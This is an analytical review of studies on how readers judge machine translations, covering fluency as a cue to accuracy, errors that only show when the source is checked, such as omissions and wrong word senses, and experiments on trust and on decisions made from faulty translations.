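P(A) is the probability that a translation is accurate before the reader knows whether it is fluent, and P(A | F) is the probability once the reader knows that it is. Fluency is useful evidence to the extent that P(A | F) is higher than P(A), which depends on how much more often accurate translations are fluent than inaccurate ones. If both are fluent equally often, P(F | A) equals P(F | not A), so P(A | F) equals P(A).

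The table shows two invented systems that each translate 1,000 sentences. Annotation studies make it possible to do the same calculation for real ones.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate sentences | 600 | 900 |
| Accurate and fluent | 540 | 882 |
| Inaccurate but fluent | 80 | 90 |
| P(A), chance that any sentence is accurate | 60% | 90% |
| P(A \| F), chance that a fluent sentence is accurate | 87% | 91% |
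| Chance that a clumsy sentence is accurate | 16% | 64% |

With the older system, a sentence in good English has an 87% chance of being accurate, compared with 60% for all sentences, and a reader who rejects clumsy sentences will avoid 320 of the 400 errors. With the newer system, good English raises the chance of accuracy by only one percentage point, because nearly all the output, including nearly all the errors, is in good English. The same reader will avoid only 10 of the 100 errors.

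The newer system is still better. Its fluent sentences are slightly more likely to be right than the older system's, and someone who believes them all will seldom be wrong. But that is because the system is accurate overall, and the wording of a particular sentence gives almost no further evidence that it is correct. The newer system makes a quarter as many errors as the older one, but more errors that a reader can't spot (90 compared with 80).

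Reber and Unkelbach used Bayes' rule to ask whether people are justified in treating ease as a sign of truth. They assumed that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process, so the answer depends only on the proportion of true statements a person has met. They concluded that ease is a justified cue as long as more than half of those statements are true.

This is a lenient standard. In one of their examples, 90% of repeated statements are true, and people judge 60% of both the true and the false ones to be true. These people are right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), which is better than chance. But they would be right 90% of the time if they ignored ease and called everything true.

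A cue can also be very informative and still fail the test. One of the paper's reviewers imagined that only one statement in a thousand is true, that a third of true statements are easy to process, and that only one false statement in a thousand is easy to process. An easy statement then has about a one-in-four chance of being true. Relying on ease would not be justified, because that chance is below half, even though an easy statement is about 250 times more likely to be true than a randomly chosen one.

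Readers need a way to tell accurate translations from inaccurate ones, and fluency used to be a fairly good guide. In the 1994 evaluations that White examined, highly fluent translations were also highly adequate. Readers whose habits come from software of that period, or from text written by people, may still treat good English as strong evidence of accuracy, though it no longer is.

People can reinterpret a cue when they think the odds have changed. Reber and Unkelbach describe experiments by Skurnik and colleagues in which participants who believed that most familiar statements were false took familiarity as a sign of falsehood. People may not adjust unless they are told. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition was about the same whatever proportion of the statements in an experiment was true. But experimenters usually choose statements that participants can't check, so the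 participants had little chance to notice the proportion.

### Relying on a translation without believing it

Suppose a traveller at a foreign station photographs a notice, and an app translates it as "The train now leaves from platform 4." The traveller thinks there is only a 40% chance that this is right. But the station has four other platforms, each with a 15% chance of being the right one, and there is nobody to ask, so going to platform 4 is still the best choice. An observer would see the traveller relying completely on the translation, even though the traveller thinks it is probably wrong.

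Ease, credibility and past experience all explain why someone might believe a translation. The traveller relies on the translation for lack of alternatives, whether or not they believe it. Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that people without strong Spanish relied on translations because they could not assess them is also consistent with this explanation. The psychology experiments did not test this, because they measured belief in statements and did not require anyone to act on one.

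Doubt about a translation has more effect on what readers do when they can safely wait. A patient who is unsure what a translated label says about milk may be able to put off taking the tablets until a pharmacy opens, but a traveller who doubts a translated notice has to decide before the train leaves.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations can all be true of the same reader, but they lead to different predictions about what would change that reader's mind or behaviour. The table gives the simplest form of each explanation.

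| Change | Ease of processing | Credibility of the source | Inference from experience | Lack of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translation in pale type | Less belief | No change if the page still looks professional | No change | No change |
| The same translation in a shoddy app that readers know runs the same software | No change | Less belief | No change | No change |
| A general warning that fluent output can be wrong | Little change | Less belief in all the system's output | Less belief, if this is news to the reader | Same reliance, even if belief falls |
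| A more serious decision | No change | No change | Same belief, but more checking where possible | Same reliance if checking is impossible |
| Feedback on which fluent sentences were wrong | Ease counts for less, perhaps in other texts too | Less belief in all the system's output | Belief moves towards the actual accuracy rate | Same reliance, even if belief falls |
| A bilingual colleague in the next room | No change | No change | Same belief, but the reader may check | Much less reliance, same belief |

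Placing a fluent sentence after several clumsy ones could provide another test. Hansen and colleagues reported in 2008 that ease has a stronger effect when it is unexpected, which would make the fluent sentence more believable. If readers are judging the source, the clumsy sentences should make the fluent one less believable. Aktepe and Heck tried to reproduce the surprise effect with colour contrast and could not, so the first prediction has less support than it once did.

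Research on repetition suggests that warnings may not help much. In their review, Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect of repetition between studies that warned participants that some statements might be false and studies that did not. The same may be true of higher stakes, since the review cites evidence that the effect persists when participants have an incentive to be accurate.

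The effect of repetition was 0.10 in studies that asked people to judge the truth of each statement when they first saw it, against 0.42 in studies that gave them an unrelated task. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, found no effect when people were concentrating on accuracy. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging a statement prompts people to recall what they know about the subject. This may help less with translations, since knowing about medicines will not reveal a missing *nicht*.

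Specific information about what was false had the largest effects. When statements first appeared with some sign that they were false, repetition on average made them seem less true than new ones (−0.18). A plain "false" label had no reliable effect, while feedback and information that the source was unreliable had strong effects, though only a few studies tested each. Unkelbach also used feedback to teach participants to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, telling them whether they had judged the easy statements correctly. A patient reading the leaflet alone gets no such feedback.

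## Studies in which readers mark a translation before and after seeing the source

A bilingual reader can help show what a monolingual reader would miss. The bilingual reader first reads only the translation and marks whatever seems wrong, then compares it with the source and marks the errors of meaning. Any error marked only on the second pass is one the reader missed when reading the translation alone. For example, if the source says not to take the tablets with milk, the translation "Take the tablets with milk" would probably get no mark on the first pass but be marked as a serious error on the second.

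The source has to come second, because readers who have seen it can no longer judge the translation on its own. Using the same reader for both passes also helps, because differences between two people's marks would partly reflect their own habits and standards.

### Hidden errors in translated reviews

Popović (2020), in *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, used this design on 222 translated reviews of films and Amazon products, containing 19,837 words. Google Translate, Bing and Amazon Translate translated the reviews from English into Croatian and Serbian in January 2020. The annotators were students and researchers in computational linguistics, fluent in English and native speakers of the target language. They read whole reviews and usually left about two weeks between the first marking and the second.

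On the first pass, before seeing the English source, readers marked text they could not understand as a major problem and understandable text with faulty grammar or style as a minor one. On the second pass, with the source, they marked an error as major if it changed the meaning of the English. The table compares the two passes. In each row, dividing the number of errors by the number of words gives the chance that a word was seriously wrong.

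| First pass, translation only | Words | Words with a major error of meaning | Chance of a major error | Share of all major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major problem | 1,887 | 885 | 47% | 45.1% |
| Minor problem | 2,673 | 490 | 18% | 24.9% |
| No problem | 15,277 | 588 | 4% | 30.0% |
| All words | 19,837 | 1,963 | 10% | 100% |

Comprehensibility was a useful cue to accuracy with these systems. A word that caused no difficulty had a 4% chance of being seriously wrong, compared with 10% for all words and 47% for words the annotators could not understand. But so many words caused no difficulty that they still accounted for 30% of the major errors, an average of between two and three words per review. Another quarter were in text that seemed only slightly faulty, which Popović considers potentially misleading.

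One translation of a film review rendered "mummy" as "mother" in the phrase "the special effects with the mummy's ghost". The annotator fully understood the translated sentence and could not have known it was wrong without seeing the English. Another translation changed "extremely uncomfortable" to "extremely awkward", which also raised no suspicion. But when "Best readily available food coloring" became roughly "Best easy coloring of food", the annotator found it both wrong and incomprehensible.

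The software had chosen the wrong sense of an ambiguous word in "mother's ghost". Errors of this kind made up 24% of the fully hidden errors, more than any other cause Popović identified. They also made up 27% of the errors that annotators could not understand, so the cause of an error does not reliably predict whether readers will notice it. A wrong sense is hard to spot only if it fits the surrounding text.

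Readers also rejected good translations. Of the 1,887 words the annotators could not understand, 660 (35%) were correct and another 342 had only minor errors. About a third of the 660 were hard to understand because of problems nearby. For example, one reviewer thought that the kind of shipping the seller wanted ought to come with "a better presentation", but a missing word and a few bad ones made the translation so hard to follow that the annotator marked correct words as incomprehensible too. A reader who ignored every confusing passage would have avoided fewer than half of the major errors and missed a good deal of accurate information.

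### Missing words and other types of error

Omissions are especially hard to notice. Popović's annotators marked each place where something seemed to be missing, first from the translation alone and then with the source. They made 71.5% of these marks only after seeing the source, 19.2% only before, and 9.3% both times. Popović puts the hidden share of omissions at about 70%, but the total includes the marks made only on the first pass, where nothing from the source was missing. Without those marks, the hidden share is 71.5 / (71.5 + 9.3), or 88%. When annotators suspected an omission from the translation alone, they were wrong about two times in three.

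Older systems left more obvious gaps. In *A Fine-grained Error Analysis of NMT, PBMT and RBMT Output for English-to-Dutch*, Van Brussel, Tezcan and Macken compared translations of the same 665 sentences by three commercial systems: Systran, which used hand-written rules; Google's phrase-based statistical system; and the neural system that replaced it. For every omission, an annotator judged whether a reader could tell from the Dutch alone that something was missing.

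| System | Omissions | Not evident from the Dutch | Share not evident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 43 | 3 | 7% |
| Statistical | 115 | 26 | 23% |
| Neural | 62 | 43 | 69% |

Google's neural system made about half as many omissions as its statistical one, but more of them were hidden (43 compared with 26). The invented systems in the previous section followed the same pattern.

The two systems also left out different kinds of words. The rule-based system mostly dropped function words, such as articles and prepositions, which often spoils the grammar. The neural system mostly dropped content words, and sometimes whole phrases, while keeping the sentence grammatical. One English sentence mentions a colleague in Kinshasa who is busy with a similar project, "with which we would like to collaborate more effectively". The Dutch translation says "with which we collaborate more effectively",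 which states the hoped-for improvement as fact.

The annotator in this comparison already knew that each sentence was missing something. An ordinary reader would not be looking for a gap, so they would probably miss more than 69% of the omissions.

*On nature and causes of observed MT errors* (Popović, 2021) breaks down errors by type in a larger version of the Croatian and Serbian collection, with 3,334 segments from ten systems, marked by 15 people. The table gives the percentage of words with an error of meaning that caused no comprehension problem. In the first column of figures, the same person did both passes. In the second, one person judged comprehensibility and another judged accuracy.

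| Type of error | Hidden, same person | Hidden, different people |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 81.7% | 88.2% |
| Hallucination | 42.8% | 57.1% |
| Negation | 31.7% | 40.4% |
| Wrong translation of a word or phrase | 29.3% | 31.9% |
| Wrong sense of an ambiguous word | 27.8% | 34.6% |
| Spelling or grammar error in the source | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Word left untranslated | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Word that does not exist | 4.3% | 10.0% |
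| All errors | 33.6% | 45.0% |

The overall figure of 33.6% appears to include both minor and major errors. Counting both in the 2020 data gives almost the same result (34%), but the two collections overlap, so this is not independent confirmation. The figure rises to 45% when different people mark the translation before and after seeing the source, partly because they disagree about what is wrong. But a real monolingual reader is also a different person from the bilingual who checks the translation, so neither column is an exact estimate of what such a reader would miss.

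Popović assigned every word within the scope of a faulty negation to the negation category, and annotators considered more than half of those words correct, so the 31.7% figure does not mean that readers failed to notice that share of missing "nots". The hallucination figure is probably based on a handful of words, since the paper's percentages for this category all fit totals of seven or eight.

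The most visible errors are words left in English and words that do not exist. If developers eliminate these first, a larger share of the remaining errors will be hidden, even if there are fewer in total.

### How much the results depend on the annotators

The 30% figure for hidden major errors is less precise than it looks. In *A Reproduction Study of an Annotation-based Human Evaluation of MT Outputs*, Popović and Belz (2021) had translation students repeat the Croatian part of the annotation using the same texts and instructions. The original group had marked 8.2% of words as major errors of meaning, while the students marked 12.3%. The share of words marked as incomprehensible rose by a similar proportion, from 9.2% to 13.4%. The two groups' markings of major problems overlapped by only about 55% on either pass. Popović and Belz compared error rates rather than the share of errors missed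 on the first pass, so their results do not show whether the students also missed about 30% of the major errors.

Annotators sometimes disagreed about how much text to mark. An English reviewer advised buyers of wrist supports, "Do not get these if you are hitting the heavy bag", meaning a punchbag. The Croatian translation meant roughly "Don't understand them if you hit in heavy suitcase". One annotator marked the whole sentence as incomprehensible, while another marked only three words. Both had noticed the problem, but counting marked words makes their responses look very different.

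The annotators' knowledge of English also affected the first pass. In a questionnaire, two of the thirteen first-round participants told Popović that knowing English might have led them to treat some major comprehension problems as minor. Five had tried to work out what confusing passages were supposed to mean. People who can guess the English behind a clumsy phrase may find it easier to understand than a monolingual reader would, which would make the hidden share too high. They may also recognise a typical mistranslation that a monolingual reader would accept, which would make the share too low. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Popović suggested using people who do not know the source language for the first pass.

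The annotators were also looking for problems, so they probably noticed more than an ordinary reader using a review to choose a film. But they marked only what they could not understand or what seemed badly written. A reader may understand a sentence and still doubt it, so some errors in the "no problem" row might not have fooled anyone.

### Believable translations that are inaccurate

Martindale and colleagues asked 63 professional translators directly how believable they found machine translations of TED talks. Neural systems had translated the talks into English from Arabic, Farsi and Korean, with 1,976 segments in each language. For each part of a talk, the translators first scored the segments for fluency and believability from the English alone, then saw the source and scored the same segments for adequacy.

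Fluency and believability had a correlation of 0.94. The correlation with adequacy was 0.73 for believability and 0.69 for fluency, so the translators' guesses about accuracy were slightly better than guesses based on fluency alone would have been. Most of the improvement came from Arabic, where the correlation was 0.71 for believability and 0.62 for fluency. In Farsi and Korean the two were nearly equal. Martindale and colleagues suggest that context helped, since an accurate segment may fit the rest of the talk even if its English is poor.

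Translations of the line about the film *Sputnik* show that believability matters as well as fluency. Besides the two already quoted, the study gives one that was both believable and fairly accurate: "'Sputnik' was in the city center, the negative. It was not affected." Another was neither: "spaghetti, the nigerian was in the middle of the city, he didn't touch it". Readers would probably reject the spaghetti version and accept the city centre one, and they would be right to do so. They would be wrong to believe the version that called *Sputnik* an interactive film, or to reject the clumsy one that said it was downtown and untouched.

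The researchers counted such cases by classifying each segment as believable or unbelievable, and as adequate or inadequate. They labelled 53.7% believable and 52.0% adequate. They also reported a figure of 22.2% for "believable but inadequate" segments, but the table doesn't make clear whether this is a percentage of all segments or only of the inadequate ones. The second seems more likely, because the researchers wrote in the text that most inadequate translations were not believable but that 19–25% of them could mislead.

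The correlation supports the same reading. For two normally distributed scores with correlation r, the proportion of cases above average on the first and below average on the second is

1/4 − arcsin(r) / 2π

With r = 0.73, about 12% of all segments are believable but inadequate. That is 24% of the half that are below average for adequacy, which is close to 22.2%. For 22.2% of all segments to be believable but inadequate, the correlation would have to be below 0.2.

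The labels make it possible to test belief as a cue. Out of 1,000 segments, 480 would be inadequate, and 22.2% of those is about 107. The other numbers can be found by subtraction.

| | Adequate | Inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 430 | 107 | 537 |
| Not believable | 90 | 373 | 463 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

About one believable segment in five was inadequate (107 of 537). The share was 17% for Arabic, 18% for Farsi and 25% for Korean. Overall, 52% of segments were adequate, compared with 80% of those that readers believed and 19% of those they disbelieved.

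These error rates are relative, because Martindale and colleagues adjusted each person's scores to that person's own average, combined them, and labelled a segment "adequate" if the result was above zero. On this definition, roughly half the segments will usually be inadequate, even if every translation is nearly perfect. The one-in-five figure therefore means that a fifth of the segments people found more believable than usual were less accurate than usual, not that a fifth of believable translations were wrong.

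The strength of the correlations also depends on the translation systems. The researchers deliberately chose systems that would vary widely in quality, with BLEU scores from 11.6 for Korean to 26.6 for Arabic. It is easier to tell a good translation from "spaghetti, the nigerian" than from one with a single wrong number. If a newer system's output were all fairly good, belief would probably correlate less strongly with the remaining differences in quality.

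The translators also had an advantage over ordinary readers. They were proficient in the source languages, and after the first part of each long talk they had seen some of the original, so they could better predict what the speaker would say next. They scored each segment's accuracy soon after deciding whether to believe it, which may have made the two scores more alike.

### A study in which translators rarely needed the source

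Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, repeated the two-pass design and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Four professional translators who worked for eBay judged Brazilian Portuguese translations of English travel reviews and eBay help pages, produced by public Microsoft and DeepL systems in February 2024. They rated 124 sentences in context and marked errors, first without the source and then, a week later, with it.

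Readers' average ratings barely changed after they saw the source. On one set of texts, Microsoft's average went from 3.7 to 3.8 out of 5. On another, readers rated DeepL well above Microsoft both before and after seeing the source. Picinini and Castilho also sorted 333 errors by whether they could be detected from the translation alone, and classed 325 (97.6%) as detectable, including 143 of the 149 major errors.

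Context made some errors easy to find. Portuguese has different words for the wall of a room, a wall around a property and the wall of a fortress, and one translation used all three for the Great Wall of China. In another, a help page about buying "as a guest" used the word for a hotel guest. Any attentive Portuguese reader could find these odd, but a translator who knows English can also see at once that the original word in the second example must have been "guest".

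The 97.6% is not directly comparable with the results for Croatian and Serbian, because Popović's 30% is a share of major errors of meaning, while the 333 errors also include faults of spelling, punctuation, grammar and style. Readers can see most of these faults without the source. A translation with many of them and a few errors of meaning that readers cannot see without the source could therefore still have a high overall detection rate.

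People also don't always detect the errors that they could. One translator marked 6 errors in the Microsoft translations on the first pass and 17 on the second, so at least 11 of the 17 were new. Such increases across the four translators and the different sets of output add up to at least 39 new marks out of 338 on the second pass, or 12%. The real number could be higher, because translators also dropped some of their earlier marks. Picinini and Castilho classed only 8 errors as undetectable, so the translators seem to have overlooked many others that they could in principle have found. Most readers pay less attention than a professional asked to look for mistakes.

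Similar averages do not rule this out. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) warns that a language model judging translations can agree well with human scores on average but fail on omissions, negation and names, where the source is needed to judge correctly. Human ratings could hide the same weakness if few test sentences contain such errors.

Some of the errors that the translators could not detect would matter to a customer. The translation of an English help page left out the sentence "You need an eBay account to bid on an auction item," which followed an explanation that people can usually buy items under $5,000 without an account. The translation of a travel review called a steep mountain ridge "incredible." A reader would have no reason to question either translation and might take the second as a recommendation.

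The study does support monolingual evaluation for some purposes. A company comparing two systems may be able to identify the better one without paying for bilingual checking. Picinini and Castilho also cite a 2014 experiment in which a subject expert, working without the source, confidently corrected 87% of the sentences in a machine translation. A bilingual check found 96% of those corrections appropriate, so subject knowledge can apparently make up for a good deal of missing source text. A few missed errors are tolerable when choosing between systems, but even one can mislead a customer who relies on a single sentence to learn whether an account is required.

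The eBay translators were nearly as confident judging a single system's output without the source as with it, rating their confidence at 8.0 out of 10 before seeing it and 9.25 after.

### Translations by language models

All these two-pass studies used conventional translation systems, and no equivalent study of large language models appears to have been published. The share of errors that readers notice only after seeing the source could be higher for language models if most of their remaining errors are fluent, or lower if they make fewer omissions.

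Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a related question in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*. They showed 306 English speakers an English source beside what was supposedly its translation into Chinese and back. The "translation" was actually a paraphrase that GPT-4 had written to make the English easier to read. Some participants saw the paraphrase unchanged, and others saw a version that a researcher had revised to restore lost content. Everyone rated the overall quality of the "translation" compared with the original on a seven-point scale.

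For simple stories, the more faithful version scored 0.58 points higher. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.02, although the faithful version shared far more content words with the source (an overlap of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 for the paraphrase). The participants could read the source in their own language, but their ratings did not reflect how much of the source was missing from the paraphrase.

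This study provides weaker evidence about translation than the annotation studies do. It used no translated texts, had only two texts at each level of difficulty, and tested the two versions in separate periods. Its single score for overall quality also doesn't show whether people failed to notice that content was lost or noticed and preferred the version that was easier to read.

Two-pass studies treat the errors that people mark with the source in front of them as the full set. But if Mao and colleagues' participants did overlook lost content in difficult prose, bilingual annotators may overlook some too. These studies don't count errors that annotators miss on both passes, so the true share of hidden errors could be higher than reported.

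## Experiments on trust and on decisions made from a translation

Annotators are asked to look for errors, but most readers are trying to do something else, such as follow the news or find a room. An error matters to them only if it changes what they believe or do. Experimenters can test whether an error does so by giving some people a translation with errors chosen in advance and others a sound one, then comparing how they respond.

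### Trust before and after a correction

In the pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat, participants from an online panel in the United States read five short passages of machine-translated news. For each passage, they first saw only the English translation, rated their trust in it and in the system as a whole, and answered a question about the gist. Then they read a human translation of the same passage and said whether their opinion had changed.

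The first, second, third and fifth translations were good and were the same for everyone. The fourth was another good translation for 29 people (the control group), a clumsy one for 32 and a misleading one for 28. The three versions of the fourth translation came from different systems that had translated the same passage for the WMT16 evaluation, so the topic could not explain any difference between the groups.

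Martindale and Carpuat hypothesised that misleading translations would do more damage. They based this on an earlier experiment in which people tried to recognise a face they had memorised while a computer suggested answers. Wrong suggestions lowered trust much more when people had accepted them than when they had rejected them. A reader who believes a misleading translation and then sees the correct version is in much the same position as someone who accepted a wrong suggestion.

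The opposite happened. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 after the third translation to 2.31 after the clumsy one, then recovered as soon as people saw the good fifth translation. Among those who saw the misleading translation, trust in the system fell by only 0.21, which did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.18). Trust in the misleading translation itself rose slightly when readers saw the human version, from 3.00 to 3.11, though a change that small is probably due to chance.

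The study had so few people that it could easily have missed a real loss of trust, so the p-value of 0.18 doesn't show that the misleading translation had little effect. Changes in trust in the group that read it had a standard deviation of 1.50. If the control group's changes varied about as much, the misleading translation lowered trust by roughly half a point compared with a good one, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of about 0.3 to a loss of about 1.3.

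The paper also does not report a direct comparison between the clumsy and misleading groups, which it would need to show that clumsy wording damages trust more than inaccuracy does. The published figures allow a rough comparison. Trust changed by −1.19 in the clumsy group and −0.21 in the misleading group, a difference of almost a point. That difference would be statistically significant (t is about 2.2) even if each person's ratings before and after the clumsy translation were unrelated. So the clumsy passage probably reduced trust more than the misleading one, but its clumsiness may not have been the reason.

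The clumsy passage was also very hard to understand. Each question about the gist offered two answers with opposite meanings, and people who had answered all the other questions correctly did no better than guessing on the one about this passage, which half of them got wrong. Martindale and Carpuat therefore ignored that question when deciding whose answers to keep, although they excluded people in the other two groups who got the fourth question wrong. Annotators had also rated the passage fairly low for adequacy, though not as low as for fluency. Participants may have lost trust because they could not understand the passage, and not because it was badly written.

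Readers of the misleading translation stayed in the analysis only if they chose the gist that matched the faulty English, so all those included had picked up the wrong meaning. But Martindale and Carpuat acknowledge that they did not repeat the question after the human translation, so they did not check whether readers understood the correction. Someone who skimmed it, or who saw two well-written passages about the same event, might never have noticed that the two disagreed. The small change in trust could mean that readers noticed the error and didn't mind it, or that they never noticed it.

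The groups also differed before the experiment began. Of the people who later saw the misleading translation, 57% had a positive opinion of machine translation, compared with 31% of those who saw the clumsy one. Participants in all three groups found the third translation confusing, although annotators had rated it as good, so trust dipped just before the test passage. Because each group saw only one version of a single test passage, the results may reflect peculiarities of those texts.

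The statistical tests also have a fault, but it matters less. Two of them treat one person's ratings at two moments as if they came from two people, so 32 participants count as 64. For the clumsy translation, this probably makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because each person's ratings tend to be consistent and a paired test would have accounted for that. The comparison between the misleading group and the control group involved different people, so it does not have this problem.

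### Choosing a picture from a translation

Participants in the pilot had no reason to act on the news they read. Xiao and colleagues, including Martindale and Carpuat, added a decision with a right answer. They asked museum visitors to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item by working out where in the building the speaker had been.

The game had four rounds. In each, participants read a Spanish message about a place and its English translation, and rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic. They chose which of two pictures showed the place, rated their confidence in the choice, and learned whether it was right. The translations in the first and last rounds were accurate. Those in the second and third contained errors, and Xiao and colleagues randomly assigned each person to see one of three types of error.

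| Type of error | Meaning of the Spanish | English translation | Right picture | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency error without impact | I looked at a string instrument in a display case | Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase. | Instruments in a shop window | A karaoke display |
| Adequacy error without impact | I stepped on letters and signs from many languages | Write letters and signs of many languages. | A floor covered in characters | A girl looking at a newspaper on a screen |
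| Adequacy error with impact | I stepped on letters and signs from many languages | Write letters and signs of many languages. | A floor covered in characters | Sticky notes about favourite foreign words |

An error has "impact" if it favours the wrong picture. The same mistranslation appears in both adequacy conditions. It does no harm when the picture of the floor is paired with the newspaper, because the floor is still the better match for "letters and signs of many languages", but when the floor is paired with the sticky notes, the word "write" leads the reader to the wrong picture. The design can therefore separate the effect of an inaccurate sentence from the effect of being misled by it.

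Participants' knowledge of Spanish made a large difference. In this table, "noticed" means a group rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones.

| Knowledge of Spanish | People | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Chose worse after adequacy errors with impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

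In the statistical model, an adequacy error with impact cut the odds of choosing the right picture to about a ninth of what they were with a correct translation. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right about half the time. People with better Spanish were more confident, but confidence did not vary significantly with the type of error, so there is no sign that people felt less sure when a translation was misleading them.

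This experiment is much better evidence than trust ratings that readers act on fluent errors. The English translation suggested a particular wrong picture, and people who could not check it against the Spanish chose that picture more often. However, a wrong choice had no consequences outside the game, and Xiao and colleagues caution that visitors who volunteer for a language experiment may examine translations more closely than most people do.

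The finding that people who knew no Spanish failed to notice even clumsy English is less certain. This group had only about 21 people for each type of error, and each person saw two faulty translations. A difference that was clear in the much larger group with some Spanish could fail to show up in a group that small. Native English speakers who helped check the materials could identify the fluency errors from the English alone, so people who looked for the errors could see them.

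The wording of the question may have played a part. Participants judged whether the translation seemed correct, and someone who knows no Spanish can reasonably answer "unclear" every time, giving good and bad translations the same rating without believing either. People with less Spanish tended to give lower ratings, which fits this explanation better than the idea that they accepted whatever they read.

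### Problems with the test sentences

Fluency is difficult to separate from adequacy in practice, and the museum sentences don't fully separate them. Each type of error had only four examples, and all four fluency errors also damage the meaning. "String instrument" becomes "bristle instrument", "books" becomes "bros", "tree" becomes "aol", and thoughts about a book on a sticky note become "my thoughts on the sticky book". Readers could still work out the right answer from the pictures.

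Some of the adequacy errors also have visible faults. "Write letters and signs of many languages" and "Take it to the third floor" are commands, which is odd in a message about where somebody has been. But "I listened to the babbles of a little baby" counts as an adequacy error only because the Spanish specifies a baby girl. Few readers would mark that as a mistake, and failing to notice it is weak evidence about their judgment.

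The choice of words may also explain why people with some Spanish noticed one kind of error but not the other. Beginners learn *libros* ("books") and *árbol* ("tree"), so they could spot "bros" and "aol" by looking at the Spanish. In *pantallas chicas* ("small screens"), they are likely to recognise *chicas* as the word for "girls", which would seem to confirm the faulty translation "There were several girls in glasses". Similarly, *historia* can mean "story" or "history", so "I saw history come to life" looks right to someone who knows only the second meaning.

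Xiao and colleagues generated the translations with language models, including GPT-4 and a small Llama model. To provoke errors, they sometimes misspelled the Spanish or deleted parts of it. The experiment can show how people respond to such errors, but not how often they would encounter them in an ordinary translation app.

### Does being misled reduce trust?

After the last round, participants rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 2.81 for those who had seen fluency errors, 2.90 for those who had seen adequacy errors with impact, and 3.00 for those who had seen adequacy errors without impact. Xiao and colleagues report that the first two averages were each significantly lower than the third but did not differ significantly from each other.

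These differences are tiny, and the statistics behind them are puzzling. The standard errors of the averages are 0.20 to 0.21, larger than any of the gaps. The differences could still be real, because the averages are adjusted for characteristics such as age and experience, which can add uncertainty that all three averages share. But with about 150 people in each group, a gap of 0.10 would normally be significant only if answers within a group had a standard deviation below about 0.4. That would require remarkably similar answers, so the reuse ratings are best treated as a hint.

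These limited results agree with the pilot on one point, that people thought worse of a system after clumsy translations than after errors of meaning that had no consequences for them. The misleading news passage in the pilot was such an error, since participants did not have to use the information.

The two studies differ on errors that cause harm, which only the museum experiment included. In that experiment, being misled lowered visitors' willingness to use the system about as much as clumsy wording did. The results may differ because visitors who chose the wrong picture found out at once, while readers in the pilot had to notice for themselves that two passages disagreed. People may penalise a system for misleading them when they find out. This explanation would reconcile the results and fit the face recognition experiment, but the museum's reuse ratings are too uncertain to establish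 it.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether people who don't know the source language react to clumsy wording. Participants in the pilot reacted strongly without seeing the source, but museum visitors who knew no Spanish rated clumsy translations no lower than correct ones. Part of the difference may be that the pilot used a passage so garbled that people could only guess its gist, while most of the museum sentences had one strange word. The small number of visitors without Spanish and the wording of the rating question could explain the rest.

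The studies also differed in how long the damage lasted. In the pilot, one good translation restored trust. In the museum study, people answered the question about future use after a final accurate translation, so any loss of willingness had persisted despite it. Neither study followed people beyond a single session.

### Relying on a translation without a way to check it

The museum study is best known for concluding that people without strong Spanish relied on faulty translations because they lacked strategies for assessing them. If so, warning people that translations can be wrong will not help those who already have doubts but don't know how to resolve them.

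The evidence comes partly from a question at the end of the game, which asked participants whether they had judged the translations by intuition or with no strategy, by comparing the Spanish and English texts, or by using their knowledge of Spanish. People with better Spanish were more likely to say they had used it. Those who had seen adequacy errors with impact were more likely to report comparing the texts, presumably because they had learned that some of their choices were wrong. Comparing the texts did not prevent bad decisions among people without strong Spanish.

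A question with three options can't show what people did when they "compared" texts they could not fully read. They might have looked for familiar words, checked that names and numbers matched, or noticed that the English was much shorter than the Spanish. Some of these strategies would catch errors in longer texts, but none had much chance of working on messages of four to twelve words.

Participants were also in the same position as the traveller with the translated platform notice. They could not look up a word, ask a Spanish speaker or decline to answer, so it made sense to choose the picture that matched the English. This always led to the right answer for two of the three types of error. It failed only in the two rounds with harmful errors, which participants could not identify in advance.

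So the museum experiment cannot show whether people would have used a better source of information if they had one. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave readers one at a price. Forty-five people recruited online worked through 16 short passages about sport or science. They could listen to each French sentence and read a machine translation of it, then either accept the translation or replace it with a professional one. A fixed question-answering program then used the finished passage to answer a multiple-choice question, so participants could not rely on their own knowledge of the subject.

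A correct answer was worth 12 points if the participant replaced no sentences, 9 if they replaced one out of four, 6 if they replaced two, and nothing if they replaced all four. A participant who missed an error that caused a wrong answer lost 6 points. Eleven of the 16 passages contained such an error. A participant who accepted every translation would have scored −6 in total, and one who replaced every sentence would have scored 0, so participants had to find the bad sentences to do well.

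Over the course of the game, people with basic French tended to replace more sentences than necessary when professional help was one click away. Han and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to avoid the penalty. The finding supports the view that people who can't assess a translation may rely on it only until something better is available.

They were also not very good at choosing which sentences to replace. The 13 people with basic French averaged 38.5 points, and the program answered 64% of their questions correctly. If every passage had four sentences and every faulty passage had one bad sentence, someone who replaced two sentences at random would average 30 points and 66% correct answers. The 14 people fluent in French averaged 57 points and 70% correct answers, so they gained more from each replacement.

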